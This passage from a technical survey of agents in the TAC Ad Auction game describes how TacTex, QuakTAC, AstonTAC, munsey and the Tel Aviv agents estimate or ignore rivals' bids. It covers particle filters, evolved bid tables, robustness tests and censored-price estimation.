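| Separate bid estimator alone | −306 | .113 |
| Joint bid estimator alone | −284 | .150 |
| No parameter model | −254 | .133 |

Planning sales over several days mattered most. The unaltered TacTex's sales over five days averaged 1.4 times its capacity, and the version with a constant target aimed for the same total. The constant-target version made about as many sales but timed them badly. A loss of 7,362 would have put TacTex fourth in the final.

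Knowing rivals' spending limits was worth far more than slightly better estimates of their bids. MetroClick's ad was off the page for 41% of the "null:dvd" searches, and during those searches every ad below it moved up at no extra cost. An agent that predicts MetroClick's ad will stay up all day underestimates how many clicks its own bid will bring, so it bids too much for its target, sells more than planned and uses up capacity it needs later.

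A drop of about 300 is under half a percent of TacTex's score and could be due to chance. The bid estimator experiments replaced a good estimate with a slightly worse one, and none removed TacTex's estimates of rivals' bids altogether. They therefore show the value of refining the estimates, but we can learn little from them about the value of having estimates at all.

Pardoe later measured how much TacTex could still gain from better estimates of its rivals' bids by giving it the true bids. Compared with a version that used the separate estimator alone, this raised the score by 847, from 78,177, against seven copies of QuakTAC, and by 1,582, from 82,424, against seven copies of AstonTAC. These are gains of 1% to 2%, against opponents that made little use of spending limits.

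Two changes together could also cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses. The loss was 284 with the joint estimator alone, 287 with every sales target cut by 10%, and 1,238 with both. Apparently, an agent with a sound plan can tolerate some error in its prices, but less if it is already selling the wrong amount.

Probing helped TacTex more than averaging the two estimators did, even though TacTex probed only queries it was not targeting that day. Its targets could change quickly when a day of heavy sales dropped out of the five-day count and freed capacity, a burst of searchers arrived, or a rival lowered its bid. To compare an untargeted query with the others, TacTex needed a recent price for it.

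A missing price is more costly because reports are delayed. If TacTex returned to a query it had not probed, it would bid without knowing the price for two days before the first result could affect its bids. The loss of 812 already accounts for the money saved by not probing. At the price of the "null:dvd" click, one probe a day on all 16 queries for 60 days would have cost $193.

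## A particle filter that estimates rivals' bids from their ranking

In 2010 Pardoe and Stone designed a particle filter that could replace both of TacTex's estimators of rivals' bids. It relies on a model of each rival's bidding, learned from that rival's past games.

The filter handles one keyword at a time. At regular intervals the agent receives a report with the order of the ads on the page and its own cost per click. The filter combines these with the agent's own bid to estimate what each rival was bidding at that time. The method isn't specific to the ad auction game, and Pardoe and Stone expected it to work in any repeated second-price auction of this type where bidders regularly see the ranking.

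As in TacTex's joint estimator, each particle contains a guessed bid for every rival. Here it also keeps its guesses from every earlier report, so it represents one possible history of the whole auction. The filter uses 2,000 particles. They store past bids because a rival's next bid often depends on more than its last one. QuakTAC's bids, for example, jumped from day to day but followed a clear cycle.

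### Why ordinary sampling fails

When a new report arrives, the filter extends each history by one more set of bids and gives it a new weight:

new weight = old weight × P(report | new bids) × P(new bids | history) ÷ q(new bids)

Here q is the probability that the filter draws those particular bids. Dividing by q corrects for the filter drawing some bids more often than the rivals would place them.

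An ordinary particle filter draws the new bids from the bidder models and ignores the report until afterwards. Then q equals P(new bids | history), the two cancel, and the formula becomes

new weight = old weight × P(report | new bids)

The last factor is 1 if a set of bids produces the reported ranking and price, and 0 otherwise. Seven rivals can rank in 5,040 different orders. If they bid at random, fewer than one of the 2,000 guesses would have the right order on average, and that guess would also need the right cost per click. Real rivals are more predictable, so more guesses match, but an unusual ranking can still eliminate almost all of them. The filter then has to continue with many copies of the few that remain.

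Pardoe also tried ordinary sampling in a simpler filter that tracked each rival separately, and had similar trouble.

Pardoe and Stone's filter draws new bids only from those that fit the report, in proportion to their probability under the bidder models. By Bayes' rule, the weight is then

new weight = old weight × P(report | history)

No guess contradicts the report any more. Each guess gains or loses weight according to how likely its history made the actual report. The guesses are drawn from what statisticians call the optimal proposal distribution, which makes the weights vary as little as possible. Many particle filters don't use it because the probabilities are hard to calculate, but with a ranking the filter can calculate them one rival at a time, from the top down.

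### The probability of a ranking

For each rival, let f(x) be the probability that its next bid is x, according to its bidder model. Let U(x) be the probability that the rival ranked just above it bid at least x, given that all the higher rivals' bids fit the report. For the top rival, U(x) is 1. The table gives the probability that a rival's bid fits the report, depending on the rival's place. The last column applies these cases to the "null:dvd" auction, in which TacTex bid 23.5 cents, came third and paid 20.1 cents.

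| Rival's place | Bids that fit | Probability | In the "null:dvd" auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the agent | The agent's bid or more | Sum of f(x) × U(x) | MetroClick, QuakTAC |
| Directly below the agent | Exactly the agent's cost per click | f(cost per click) | UMTac09 |
| Further below | From the minimum price to the agent's cost per click | Sum of f(x) × U(x) | munsey, epflagent, AstonTAC |
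| Missing from a full page | Anything up to the lowest bid on the page | Sum of f(x) × U(x), with U for the last rival on the page | None |
| Missing from a page with room | No bid, or one below the minimum | f(0) | Schlemazl |

The filter multiplies the seven probabilities to get P(report | history). It counts Schlemazl's bid, which was below the minimum, as zero.

The rival directly below provides the strictest test of a guess, because the cost per click determines that rival's bid exactly. A guess that gave UMTac09 almost no chance of bidding 20.1 cents loses nearly all its weight, however well it predicted the other six rivals' bids.

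### An example with two rivals

Pardoe and Stone illustrate the method with two rivals, x and y, who each raise or lower their bid by $1 at every step, with equal probability. The new report shows y first, x second and the agent last with a bid of $0.25. In one guess, A, x was bidding $2.00 and y $1.50 at the time of the previous report.

From there, x can move to $1.00 or $3.00 and y to $0.50 or $2.50. Only one of the four combinations, $1.00 for x and $2.50 for y, puts y above x. Ordinary sampling would draw that combination a quarter of the time and otherwise give the guess a weight of zero.

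The new filter starts with y. Both of y's possible bids are above $0.25, so the probability that y fits is 1. The probability that x bid $1.00 is 50%, and the probability that y bid at least that much is also 50%, which gives 25%. x cannot have bid $3.00, because y cannot have bid that much. The filter therefore multiplies the weight of guess A by 0.25 and extends its history with the only bids that fit.

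A second guess shows how the filter chooses when several combinations fit. Suppose guess B had x at $1.50 and y at $3.00.

| Guess | Previous bids (x, y) | New bids that fit (x, y) | Weight multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00, $1.50 | $1.00, $2.50 | 0.25 |
| B | $1.50, $3.00 | $0.50, $2.00; $0.50, $4.00; $2.50, $4.00 | 0.75 |

Guess B already had the rivals in the reported order, so the report was three times as likely under it.

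The three combinations that fit guess B are equally likely, so the filter has to draw them equally often. It works backwards from the lowest rival, x. Two of the three combinations have x at $0.50, so the filter draws $0.50 with probability two thirds and $2.50 with probability one third. It then draws a bid for y that is higher than x's. If x is at $0.50, it draws $2.00 or $4.00 with equal probability, and if x is at $2.50, it draws $4.00. Each combination therefore comes up a third of the time.

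Working from the top down would give the wrong result. The filter would pick $2.00 or $4.00 for y with equal probability and then find a bid for x that fits. Half of its draws would pair $0.50 for x with $2.00 for y, although that combination is no more likely than the others.

To finish the update, the filter draws 2,000 guesses at random in proportion to their weights, with repeats allowed, and makes all the weights equal again. If A and B had equal weights before the report, the new set will contain about three copies of B for each copy of A.

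### Learning how each rival bids

A bidder model has to give a probability for every possible next bid. Pardoe and Stone trained a program to predict something simpler, the probability that a rival's next bid is at most b. Subtracting these probabilities for adjacent bids gives the probability of each single bid. If the program predicts a 40% chance that the bid is at most 20 cents and a 46% chance that it is at most 21 cents, the chance of a 21-cent bid is about 6%.

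The program's input is 26 numbers. Apart from b itself and the day of the game, they describe the rival's recent behavior:

- its last five bids
- its latest average position and how far that is from its average position on each of the five days before
- its highest and lowest bids, both in the whole game and in the last ten days
- the difference between b and each of these bids

Each bid in the training games gave 14 examples with different values of b. If the rival bid 30 cents, the answer is "no" when b is 20 cents and "yes" when b is 45 cents. With 40 training games, nine keywords and 59 days to predict, this gives up to 297,000 examples for each rival.

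Of the learning methods that Pardoe and Stone tried, model trees worked best. A model tree sorts the examples into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests and fits a linear formula to each group. Its estimates can be inconsistent with each other. For example, it may give a higher probability to "at most 30 cents" than to "at most 31 cents", which would make the chance of a 31-cent bid negative. The filter replaces any negative probability with a tiny positive number and rescales the rest so that they add up to 100%. This also keeps the filter from ruling out a bid just because the rival has not made it before.

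The models need rivals' past bids as input, but the agent does not know them. The filter instead uses the bid history stored in each guess, so the same model can predict different next bids for different guesses. TacTex's separate estimator kept only a probability for each possible bid, so it had no histories to supply. Pardoe and Stone tried giving the models each rival's average estimated bid for every past day, but the results were poor.

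### How accurate the estimates were

Pardoe and Stone tested the filter in the ad auction game, with TacTex's reports as the observations. They first converted the reported average positions into rankings using TacTex's method. When the cost per click was an average of several prices, the filter treated the rival just below like the ones further down, whose exact bids are unknown.

They used three sets of seven opponents. One was a mix of AstonTAC, QuakTAC, epflagent, MetroClick, Merlion and two versions of Schlemazl, another was all copies of QuakTAC, and the third was all copies of AstonTAC. For each set they played 50 games, trained the bidder models on 40 and tested the filter on the other 10. They used the nine queries that name both a manufacturer and a component, which gave 90 test episodes of 60 days per set.

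The table compares four methods by their typical error in cents for each rank, leaving out the first five days. "Simple model" is the rule from TacTex's separate estimator, in which a bid jumps, stays close to yesterday's or returns to the level of five days ago. The figures are from Pardoe's dissertation. A year earlier, Pardoe and Stone published somewhat higher errors for the learned filter against the QuakTAC and AstonTAC copies.

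| Opponents | Method | Highest bid | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Average from earlier games | 67.8 | 30.2 | 22.8 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| Mixed | Separate estimator | 68.5 | 28.9 | 19.0 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| Mixed | Filter, simple model | 60.3 | 30.4 | 18.7 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| Mixed | Filter, learned models | 45.9 | 25.5 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| QuakTAC | Average from earlier games | 19.1 | 13.5 | 10.6 | 8.6 | 7.9 |
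| QuakTAC | Separate estimator | 20.3 | 11.0 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| QuakTAC | Filter, simple model | 16.3 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| QuakTAC | Filter, learned models | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| AstonTAC | Average from earlier games | 23.4 | 12.7 | 17.8 | – | – |
| AstonTAC | Separate estimator | 18.5 | 19.8 | 18.5 | – | – |
| AstonTAC | Filter, simple model | 20.6 | 12.7 | 9.5 | – | – |
| AstonTAC | Filter, learned models | 13.5 | 10.2 | 9.2 | – | – |

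The AstonTAC rows stop at the third bid because often only three rivals appeared on the page.

The filter with learned models had the lowest error at every rank, and its lead was statistically significant everywhere except on AstonTAC's third bid. Much of the improvement came from the models rather than the sampling. With the simple model, the filter was about as accurate as the separate estimator on the second to fourth bids in the mixed field, and worse on QuakTAC's two lowest bids. This surprised Pardoe and Stone because the filter has a sounder theoretical basis. They suggested that the simple model's flaws might affect the two methods differently.

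The highest bid was the hardest to estimate for nearly every method. The bids just above and below a bid in the middle of the ranking limit how wrong its estimate can be, but the top bid has a neighbor only below it. If the second-highest rival bids 30 cents, the ranking is the same whether the top rival bids 31 cents or $1.50. Top bids also varied more, while lower bids tended to be close together. Errors in estimating the top bid matter to an agent that wants first place.

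### How much the better estimates earned

Pardoe and Stone then put the filter into TacTex and replayed 50 games against each set of opponents. The table shows how much TacTex gained over the separate estimator when it used the filter and when it was given the true bids. The gain with the true bids is the most this agent could gain from better estimates.

| Opponents | Score with the separate estimator | Gain with the filter | Gain with the true bids |
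|---|---|---|---|
| Seven QuakTAC | 78,177 | 452 | 847 |
| Seven AstonTAC | 82,424 | 926 | 1,582 |

The filter captured 53% of the possible gain against QuakTAC and 59% against AstonTAC. Both gains were statistically significant but small, about 0.6% and 1.1% of the score.

TacTex's score did not improve in the mixed field, even though the error on the top bid had fallen by a third. Pardoe and Stone attributed this to the rivals' spending limits, which TacTex estimated separately and not always well. Other agents in the mixed field relied on such limits, unlike QuakTAC and AstonTAC. Pardoe never solved the problem but thought an agent might have to estimate bids and spending limits together. This result is discouraging for real campaigns, where competitors differ and commonly have budgets.

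TacTex also assumed that its rivals would keep their latest bids. That assumption is often wrong for an agent like QuakTAC, whose bids move in cycles, even if TacTex estimates the latest bid perfectly. Pardoe and Stone proposed running the bidder models forward to predict future bids, but did not test the idea.

### What the filter needs

The filter works only if the agent regularly learns its rivals' ranking, which search engines did not report. An advertiser could search for its own keyword repeatedly and record the order of the ads, but a large campaign would need software for this, and search engines generally tried to block such programs. Pardoe and Stone noted that some companies sold this kind of data to subscribers.

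The ranking gives only the order of the bids, so the agent also needs its own cost per click, preferably as an exact price, to estimate how high they are.

The hardest condition to meet is past data on the same rivals. Pardoe and Stone trained their models on the game's logs, which contain every bid by every agent, but no real advertiser has such a record of its competitors. Although nobody had shown that it would work, Pardoe suggested starting with rough estimates of past bids, training the models on them, using the models to improve the estimates, and repeating.

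Pardoe tested how much the models depend on data from the right rival. He measured their error on the yes-or-no examples, where a program that always answered 50% would have an error of 0.50. The model trained on QuakTAC in the mixed field had an error of 0.21 on QuakTAC and 0.23 on AstonTAC, while the model trained on AstonTAC had an error of 0.11 on AstonTAC. Some agents were much easier to predict than others. MetroClick rarely changed its bids, and the model trained on it had an error of 0.04. One version of Schlemazl bid so erratically that the model trained on it had an error of 0.37.

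A model trained on the same agent against different opponents was almost as good as one trained against the current opponents. If real advertisers are like these agents, a bidder could learn how a rival behaves on one keyword and use that model on another. For QuakTAC and AstonTAC, a model trained on a single new game was better than the best model of any other agent, but it took about 12 games to match a model of the same agent trained against different opponents.

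Using a model of the wrong rival can be worse than using no learned model. When Pardoe used AstonTAC's model against the seven copies of QuakTAC, TacTex's score fell by 780, more than the 452 that the filter had gained with the right model. With QuakTAC's model against AstonTAC, the score fell by 1,687, compared with a gain of 926 with the right model.

The size of the errors does not easily explain the first of these losses. Even with AstonTAC's model, the filter estimated the QuakTAC copies' bids more closely than the separate estimator did at every rank. On the highest bid, the filter's error was 15.9 cents and the separate estimator's was 20.3 cents. A lower average error does not guarantee a higher profit. The timing and direction of the errors may matter more than their typical size.

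The filter is also slow. For each of its 2,000 guesses, it calculates the probability of every possible bid by each of the seven rivals, in one-cent steps. If the highest bid on record is $2.00, possible bids go up to $2.20, and one update takes about 3 million model calculations per keyword. Pardoe considered this a problem both for the game, where a day lasts ten seconds, and for real campaigns with thousands of auctions.

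### Related methods in later work

A particle filter can also work without a ranking. *Optimization of a SSP's Header Bidding Strategy using Thompson Sampling* (2018) applies one to display advertising, where supply-side platforms, which sell advertising space for websites, compete to fill each space. After each auction, a platform learns only whether it won or lost, so the filter estimates only the probability distribution of the highest rival bid, the one the platform has to beat.

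Suppose one guess puts the chance that the highest rival bid is above $1 at 80%, and another puts it at 20%. If the platform bids $1 and loses, the first guess's weight quadruples relative to the second's. The platform chooses its next bid by Thompson sampling, which means it picks one guess at random according to the weights and makes the bid that would be best if that guess were true. While the guesses still disagree, the bids vary and bring in new information, so the platform needs no separate probe bids. On two sets of real auction data, this method did significantly better than standard methods for learning by trial and error.

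*A3M* (2026) describes a bidding agent for repeated auctions that uses neural networks to track its rivals. One network summarizes how the rivals are currently bidding and updates the summary after every auction. If the rivals' bids are hidden, another network estimates them from who won what and at what price. The agent then trains against its rivals' estimated current behavior rather than their average past behavior. The network that estimates bids has to learn from examples which bids are compatible with a result, whereas Pardoe and Stone's filter rules out incompatible bids by calculation.

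## Agents that hardly model their rivals

Pardoe and Stone's filter raised TacTex's score by about 1% at best and required millions of calculations per keyword. Several other entrants in the ad auction game did not estimate their rivals' bids, and some finished close behind TacTex.

### QuakTAC's fixed fraction

One agent that hardly modeled its rivals was QuakTAC, which came fourth in the 2009 final and which Pardoe and Stone used as a test opponent. It estimated what a click on each query was worth and bid a fixed fraction of that, as Vorobeychik describes in *A Game Theoretic Bidding Agent for the Ad Auction Game*.

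A sale earns $15 if the product comes from the agent's specialty manufacturer and $10 if it doesn't, so a sale from a query that names no manufacturer earns $11.67 on average. Suppose 40% of the people who click on "null:dvd" are shoppers, and 23% of shoppers' clicks end in a sale. A click is then worth 40% × 23% × $11.67, or $1.07. If QuakTAC bids 20% of a click's value, it bids 21 cents.

Vorobeychik ran 100 to 130 simulated games beforehand and averaged the share of shoppers on each day, and QuakTAC uses those averages in every game. Unlike TacTex, it doesn't track the searchers during a game, so it misses any burst of new ones. It does track its own sales. After a few days of heavy sales it is over capacity and a click is worth less, so its bids fall until those sales drop out of the five-day count. This probably explains the cycle that Pardoe and Stone saw in its bids.

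Vorobeychik chose the fraction by simulation. Seven agents bid the same fraction of their value, and Vorobeychik searched for the fraction that earned the eighth agent the most. The seven then switched to that fraction, and the search was repeated. At the start, everyone bid full value, which seemed natural because that is the best strategy in a second-price auction for a single item.

| Fraction bid by the seven rivals | Most profitable fraction for the eighth agent |
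|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |

The search reached an equilibrium at 20% after two steps. Everyone bidding 10% is also an equilibrium, but 10% is the best reply only to itself, so it is a poor choice for an agent unsure what the others will do. No fraction above 40% was ever the best reply. Bidding full value also did poorly in the simpler, one-off keyword auctions simulated in *Simulation-Based Game Theoretic Analysis of Keyword Auctions with Low-Dimensional Bidding Strategies* (Vorobeychik, 2012), where a single bidder could more than double its profit by bidding less if everyone else bid full value.

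In the semifinals QuakTAC bid 30%, because Vorobeychik expected some unpolished opponents to bid too much, and bidding 30% lost less than bidding 20% against very aggressive rivals. In the final it bid 20% on most queries and 10% on the query that names neither a manufacturer nor a component. The fraction rose towards 30% when the agent was over capacity and clicks were worth little.

After the tournament, Vorobeychik estimated what fraction of value the agents had bid on average. It fell from round to round and was very close to the predicted 20% by the final. So QuakTAC did, in a sense, model its rivals by assuming that they would bid as it did, and this was about right for the average rival in the final.

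### The case against learning about rivals

Vorobeychik gives two main reasons for leaving out learning. A learning agent has to bid at the start of a game, when it has no information about its rivals. It also treats their past behavior as a guide to their future behavior, although they may be learning and changing too. He also left learning out partly to measure what game theory could achieve alone. Even in the final, his predictions of prices and click rates had sizable errors, and he wrote that adding learning "seems quite desirable".

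TacTex's results weaken both objections somewhat. It had data from past games to choose its bids for the first two days. Its rivals' bids apparently became more regular as a game went on, and TacTex pulled ahead in the second half. It finished 7% above QuakTAC. But Pardoe and colleagues had also built it to plan sales over several days and to track the searchers. Perfect knowledge of the bids of seven QuakTAC copies improved its result by only about 1%, so most of the 7% must have come from something other than predicting rivals' bids.

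A fixed fraction, however, can't adjust when the field changes. In *A Knapsack-Based Approach to Bidding in Ad Auctions*, Berg, Greenwald and colleagues later tested QuakTAC over 60 games in a slightly different group of strong agents. It came sixth of eight with 70.6 thousand, and its scores varied more than any other agent's. Their own agent, which used off-the-shelf machine learning software for its predictions, came second with 77.8 thousand, behind TacTex's 80.8 thousand.

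*An Adaptive Proportional Value-per-Click Agent for Bidding in Ad Auctions* (Chatzidimitriou, Stavrogiannis and colleagues, 2013) describes Mertacor, an agent that competed in 2010. As Vorobeychik had recommended, Mertacor combined bidding a fraction of its value per click with learning during the game. A Mertacor agent won the tournament in 2012.

### AstonTAC and an evolved bidder

AstonTAC, the runner-up in 2009, responds to its rivals without estimating what any of them bids. Chang, He and Luo, in *Designing a Successful Adaptive Agent for TAC Ad Auction*, base each bid on the query's recent profit per click:

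bid = (revenue − cost) ÷ clicks × capacity factor × ranking factor

The first three numbers cover the last five days. Suppose a query brought in $500 from 400 clicks that cost $100, for a profit of $1.00 per click. If the agent has a capacity of 400 and is on track for 500 sales in five days, the capacity factor is 0.8 and the bid falls to 80 cents. The ranking factor lowers the bid further when the server gives more weight to click probability.

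If rivals raise their bids on a query, AstonTAC's clicks cost more, its profit per click falls, and it bids less on that query. The agent reacts after a delay to rivals' effect on its own costs and profits, without needing to identify which rival caused it.

Chang and colleagues ran 80 games between AstonTAC, TacTex and six "dummy" agents whose bids were partly random. AstonTAC won 54 of them and averaged 50.3 thousand to TacTex's 45.4 thousand. When Chang and colleagues replaced two of the dummies with more capable agents, one of which used balanced bidding, AstonTAC still came first, but by a very small margin. They suspect that TacTex can recognize the bidding patterns of intelligent rivals and take advantage of them. This is plausible because random bids are hard to predict, but the tests didn't isolate the effect of TacTex's model of its rivals, and Chang and colleagues had built one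 of the two agents they were comparing.

The agent listed as "munsey" in the 2009 results looks up how much to raise or lower yesterday's bid in a table of 252 numbers, with no formula for the value of a click. The number it uses depends on its sales relative to its capacity (seven levels), its latest average position (six) and how well the query matches its specialties (six). Munsey, Veilleux and colleagues, in *Born to Trade*, produced the table with a genetic algorithm, which starts with many random tables and repeatedly keeps and mixes the best.

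In the final version, an agent slightly over capacity raises its bid by 45% if it is in fourth position on its best-matching query, and cuts its bid by 47% if it is in fifth position on a query that names only one of its specialties. Nobody set these numbers by hand, and they have no obvious economic explanation.

Munsey and colleagues started with 16 tables, of which 15 were random and one never changed its bids. Each played two games against the others. The most profitable table went straight into the next generation, and the other 15 were mixtures of pairs, with better tables more likely to be parents. Every number had a 2% chance of changing at random. They ran this process eight times, let the eight winners play each other, and entered the best. It came third of 15 in the semifinals and fifth in the final.

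Because the tables played only against each other during training, some populations evolved so that every table bid low, which kept prices down and raised all their profits. Such a table may do badly against outsiders, who have no reason to keep their bids low. Munsey and colleagues planned to train later versions against the best agents from 2009. They also named competitors' behavior as information they had not yet used.

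### The Tel Aviv agents

Schain, Hertz and Mansour, at Tel Aviv University, tried to rely as little as possible on the game's published formulas. *A model-free approach for a TAC-AA trading agent* (2013) describes the agents they entered in 2010 and 2011.

The 2010 agent bid high on the seven queries that named its specialty manufacturer, its specialty component or both, and ignored the other nine. Its main decision was how to divide the day's sales target among the seven. It used regret minimization, a family of methods that gradually shift weight towards the options that have done best, so that in the long run they do almost as well as always choosing the best single option. Each query's share was proportional to e^(η × profit per sale), smoothed over time, where η sets how sharply the agent favors the more profitable queries. For example, if η is 0.5 and there are only two queries, earning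 $6 and $4 a sale, they get 73% and 27% of the sales.

This agent reached the final and came seventh of eight. Schain (2015), in *Machine Learning Algorithms and Robustness*, puts it about 30% behind TacTex in one passage and about 40% behind in another. Either gap is large compared with those in the 2009 final, where the last-place agent was 16% behind TacTex.

For 2011 the Tel Aviv group borrowed TacTex's particle filters for tracking the searchers, but replaced its exact method of counting the day's searches with a nearest-neighbour estimator. The estimator compared the day's report with 200,000 reports from old games and based its count on the three most similar. Its typical error was about 30%. Using ten times as many examples cut this only to 25% and made the agent slow to start.

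An error of that size can make the filter falsely detect a burst of searchers and discard every guess without one. If the ad had reached its spending limit during the day, the agent therefore relied less on the estimate and left a random 5% of the guesses uncorrected so that the filter could recover. It corrected all of the guesses if the ad had stayed up all day and none if the ad had not appeared. The resulting estimates of the number of searchers were almost as good as with exact counts.

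The agent assumed that the cost per click rises in a straight line with the bid, and adjusted the line after each report. It did not try to find the individual rivals' price points. To compare queries, it calculated

profit per sale = revenue per sale − (cost per click ÷ conversion rate) × (1 + browsers ÷ shoppers)

The last factor accounts for clicks from people who never buy. If 300 shoppers and 400 browsers click on an ad for "null:dvd" at 30 cents a click, and 20% of the shoppers buy, each sale costs $3.50 in clicks. At $10 in revenue a sale, the profit is $6.50.

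The agent then looked for bids that would earn the same profit per sale on every query. It started with a high profit per sale and few sales, then lowered that profit in small steps until expected sales reached the day's target. If one more sale earns $5 on one query and $3 on another, the agent should move sales from the second to the first until the two profits are equal.

Strictly, this applies to the profit on the last sale, while the formula gives the average over all sales. Suppose 10 sales earn $6.50 each, and a higher bid would bring 16 sales at $5.50 each. The total rises from $65 to $88, so the six extra sales earn only $3.83 each. The agent treated the average profit and the profit on the last sale as the same, which is correct as long as extra sales don't require a higher price. Hertz also found that the agent tended to put nearly all its sales on a few queries and then miss its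 target, because it had overestimated how much those queries would sell. A correction that favored spreading sales over more queries improved its results significantly.

The 2011 agent came third, within 3% of the winner, TacTex. With small changes, it came third again in 2012 and first in 2013. In 2012 it had led the semifinals, where it faced a different set of opponents.

### How much the rival models were worth

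The closest comparison between modelling rivals and leaving them out comes from 48 games that Hertz ran with agents from the 2010 and 2011 finals. TacTex, which models its rivals, averaged 58,146, and the 2011 Tel Aviv agent, which leaves them out, averaged 58,124. A second copy of TacTex in the same games averaged 57,929, so luck alone produced a gap about ten times as large as the one between the two designs.

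The Tel Aviv agent earned as much as TacTex without estimating individual rivals' bids or spending limits. The comparison isn't a clean test, since the two agents also differ in how they plan sales and choose bids. The Tel Aviv agent planned only one day ahead, which should have hurt its results. Like TacTex, it placed small bids with spending limits on queries outside its plan, but mainly to get reports on the searchers.

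Hertz also found that giving the Tel Aviv agent the exact click probabilities, continuation probabilities and minimum prices raised its score by 1%, and that giving it the true number of searchers in each state raised it by 2%. Neither gain was statistically significant, but giving it both sets of information raised its score by 5%, a significant gain. Hertz did not test the effect of knowing rivals' bids, but suggested that predicting them might still help, as might planning several days ahead.

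In this game, a good estimate of rivals' bids seems to be worth a few percent at most. That could still decide a tournament, since the top three agents in 2011 finished within 3% of each other, but an advertiser would have gained more from timing its sales well.

### Changing the settings

The people who built these agents had all read the game's specification. Hertz tested how much the agents depended on it by changing the game's settings without giving them the new values. Seven agents and the second copy of TacTex played 48 games under each change. The table gives average scores in thousands, leaving out the second copy. "More searchers" means that people start searching five times as often. Hertz changed the click rates by 10 percentage points and the conversion rates by 4.

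| Agent | Original | More searchers | Lower click rates | Higher click rates | Lower conversion | Higher conversion | One ad per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TacTex | 58.1 | 67.6 | 50.9 | 62.5 | 53.6 | 61.9 | 36.7 |
| Tel Aviv 2011 | 58.1 | 64.2 | 52.2 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
| Mertacor | 55.7 | 40.7 | 44.3 | 51.7 | 51.9 | 51.5 | 54.0 |
| Schlemazl | 55.4 | 62.8 | 51.3 | 59.6 | 53.1 | 59.2 | 47.1 |
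| CrocodileAgent | 50.7 | 51.5 | 44.7 | 54.7 | 45.6 | 53.4 | 40.4 |
| Tel Aviv 2010 | 49.7 | 49.4 | 43.3 | 52.7 | 44.3 | 50.6 | 39.3 |
| epflagent | 45.9 | 34.6 | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.6 | 49.3 | 40.8 |

The ranking is more informative than the scores, which partly reflect how many clicks and sales the market offers. TacTex, the 2011 Tel Aviv agent and Schlemazl took the top three places after every change in the searchers' behavior, click rates or conversion rates. Mertacor seems to have been tuned closely to the original values. It lost money even when click or conversion rates rose, and dropped from third to sixth when there were more searchers.

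With room for only one ad, TacTex fell from first place to last and lost more than a third of its score, while Mertacor's score fell by 3% and it won. According to Hertz, this happened because Mertacor had always aimed for high positions, while the others often made their money from lower positions, which no longer existed.

Hertz also changed the number of people interested in each product, which is normally 10,000. Adding people made little difference, because the agents were already selling up to their capacity. With 8,000 people the median score fell by 15%, and with 2,000 by more than 80%. Many of the agents' particle filters assume exactly 10,000 people, but any agent would do worse with a fifth of the customers, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the wrong assumption.

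Hertz and colleagues conclude that trading agents may perform very well without accurate estimates, even though estimation is presumably harder in real auctions. Their experiments support this for inaccurate numbers, since an agent can be several points off on conversion rates and keep its place in the ranking. But almost every test kept the structure of the game, with the same kinds of reports, one bid a day and opponents from the same tournament. The test with a single ad on the page did change the structure, and it reversed much of the ranking. Hertz and colleagues did not run any of the agents on a real search engine.

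Some of the tuned numbers would not carry over. Bidding 20% of value, as QuakTAC did, suited this game, but Nekipelov and colleagues estimated that bidders on Bing bid around 60%. An advertiser would need enough data to build a simulator of its own market, and would then have to run Vorobeychik's search again on it.

### Recognizing agents from their logs

Hertz also checked whether agents bid in recognizable ways. For each agent in each game of the 2011 final, a program used the logs to calculate what Hertz called a strategic fingerprint. It covered how the agent's impressions, clicks and sales were spread over five groups of queries, its average position in each group, how often its ads appeared, and how much its profit varied from day to day. The program then identified an agent by finding the three most similar fingerprints from other games. It was wrong 5.9% of the time, while guessing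 among eight agents would be wrong 87.5% of the time. Most of the errors involved Mertacor, whose behavior varied widely.

Such consistency is useful for modeling rivals. Pardoe had found that modeling the wrong rival could hurt TacTex more than modeling the right one helped, so an agent that could recognize its opponents would know which model to use. However, Hertz's fingerprints used every agent's sales and profits, and during a game an agent sees only its rivals' ads and average positions. Hertz did not test whether those would be enough to identify them.

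## Learning the price distribution from wins and losses: a study on Microsoft's search ad logs

Outside the ad auction game, an advertiser did not even get its rivals' average positions. In *Budget Optimization for Sponsored Search*, Amin, Kearns and colleagues (2012) designed an agent that combines all its rivals in each auction into one number, the price it has to beat. The agent treats this price as a random draw from a fixed but unknown distribution, which it estimates from its own wins and losses. They compare this to finance, where some models treat share prices as random although each trader acts deliberately.

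The agent bids on one keyword, and the page has room for one ad. In each period, such as a day, the agent gets a fresh budget and tries to buy as many clicks as possible. Amin and colleagues first assume that every ad shown gets a click.

### Censored prices

When the agent wins, its budget falls by the price, so it learns the price exactly. When it loses, it learns only that the price was above its bid, which is called a censored observation. Suppose five auctions went as follows.

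| Bid | Result | What the agent learns about the price |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Won | Exactly $0.60 |
| $1.00 | Lost | More than $1.00 |
| $2.00 | Won | Exactly $1.40 |
| $0.80 | Lost | More than $0.80 |
| $2.00 | Won | Exactly $0.90 |

Two of the three known prices are below $1.00, so an agent that counts only its wins would estimate that a bid of $1.00 wins with probability 2/3, or about 0.67. This estimate is too high because the agent is more likely to lose when the price is high, which leaves high prices underrepresented in its count.

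It could add the second auction, where the price was certainly above $1.00, and leave out only the fourth, where the price could have been 85 cents or $5. The answer would then be 2/4, which is still slightly too high because the omitted price was above 80 cents and so was more likely than average to be above $1.00.

The product-limit estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses all five results. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients survive when some leave the study alive. Here the price corresponds to the patient's lifetime, and the bid to how long the researchers could follow the patient.

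The estimator goes through the possible prices from the lowest up. For a price to be above $1.00, it must be none of the values up to $1.00, so

P(price > b) = product over all prices s up to b of [1 − P(price = s, given that it is at least s)]

The agent estimates each conditional probability as D(s) ÷ N(s), where D(s) is the number of auctions it won at a price of exactly s and N(s) is the number in which both its bid and the price were at least s. Only the auctions counted in N(s) could have revealed a price of s.

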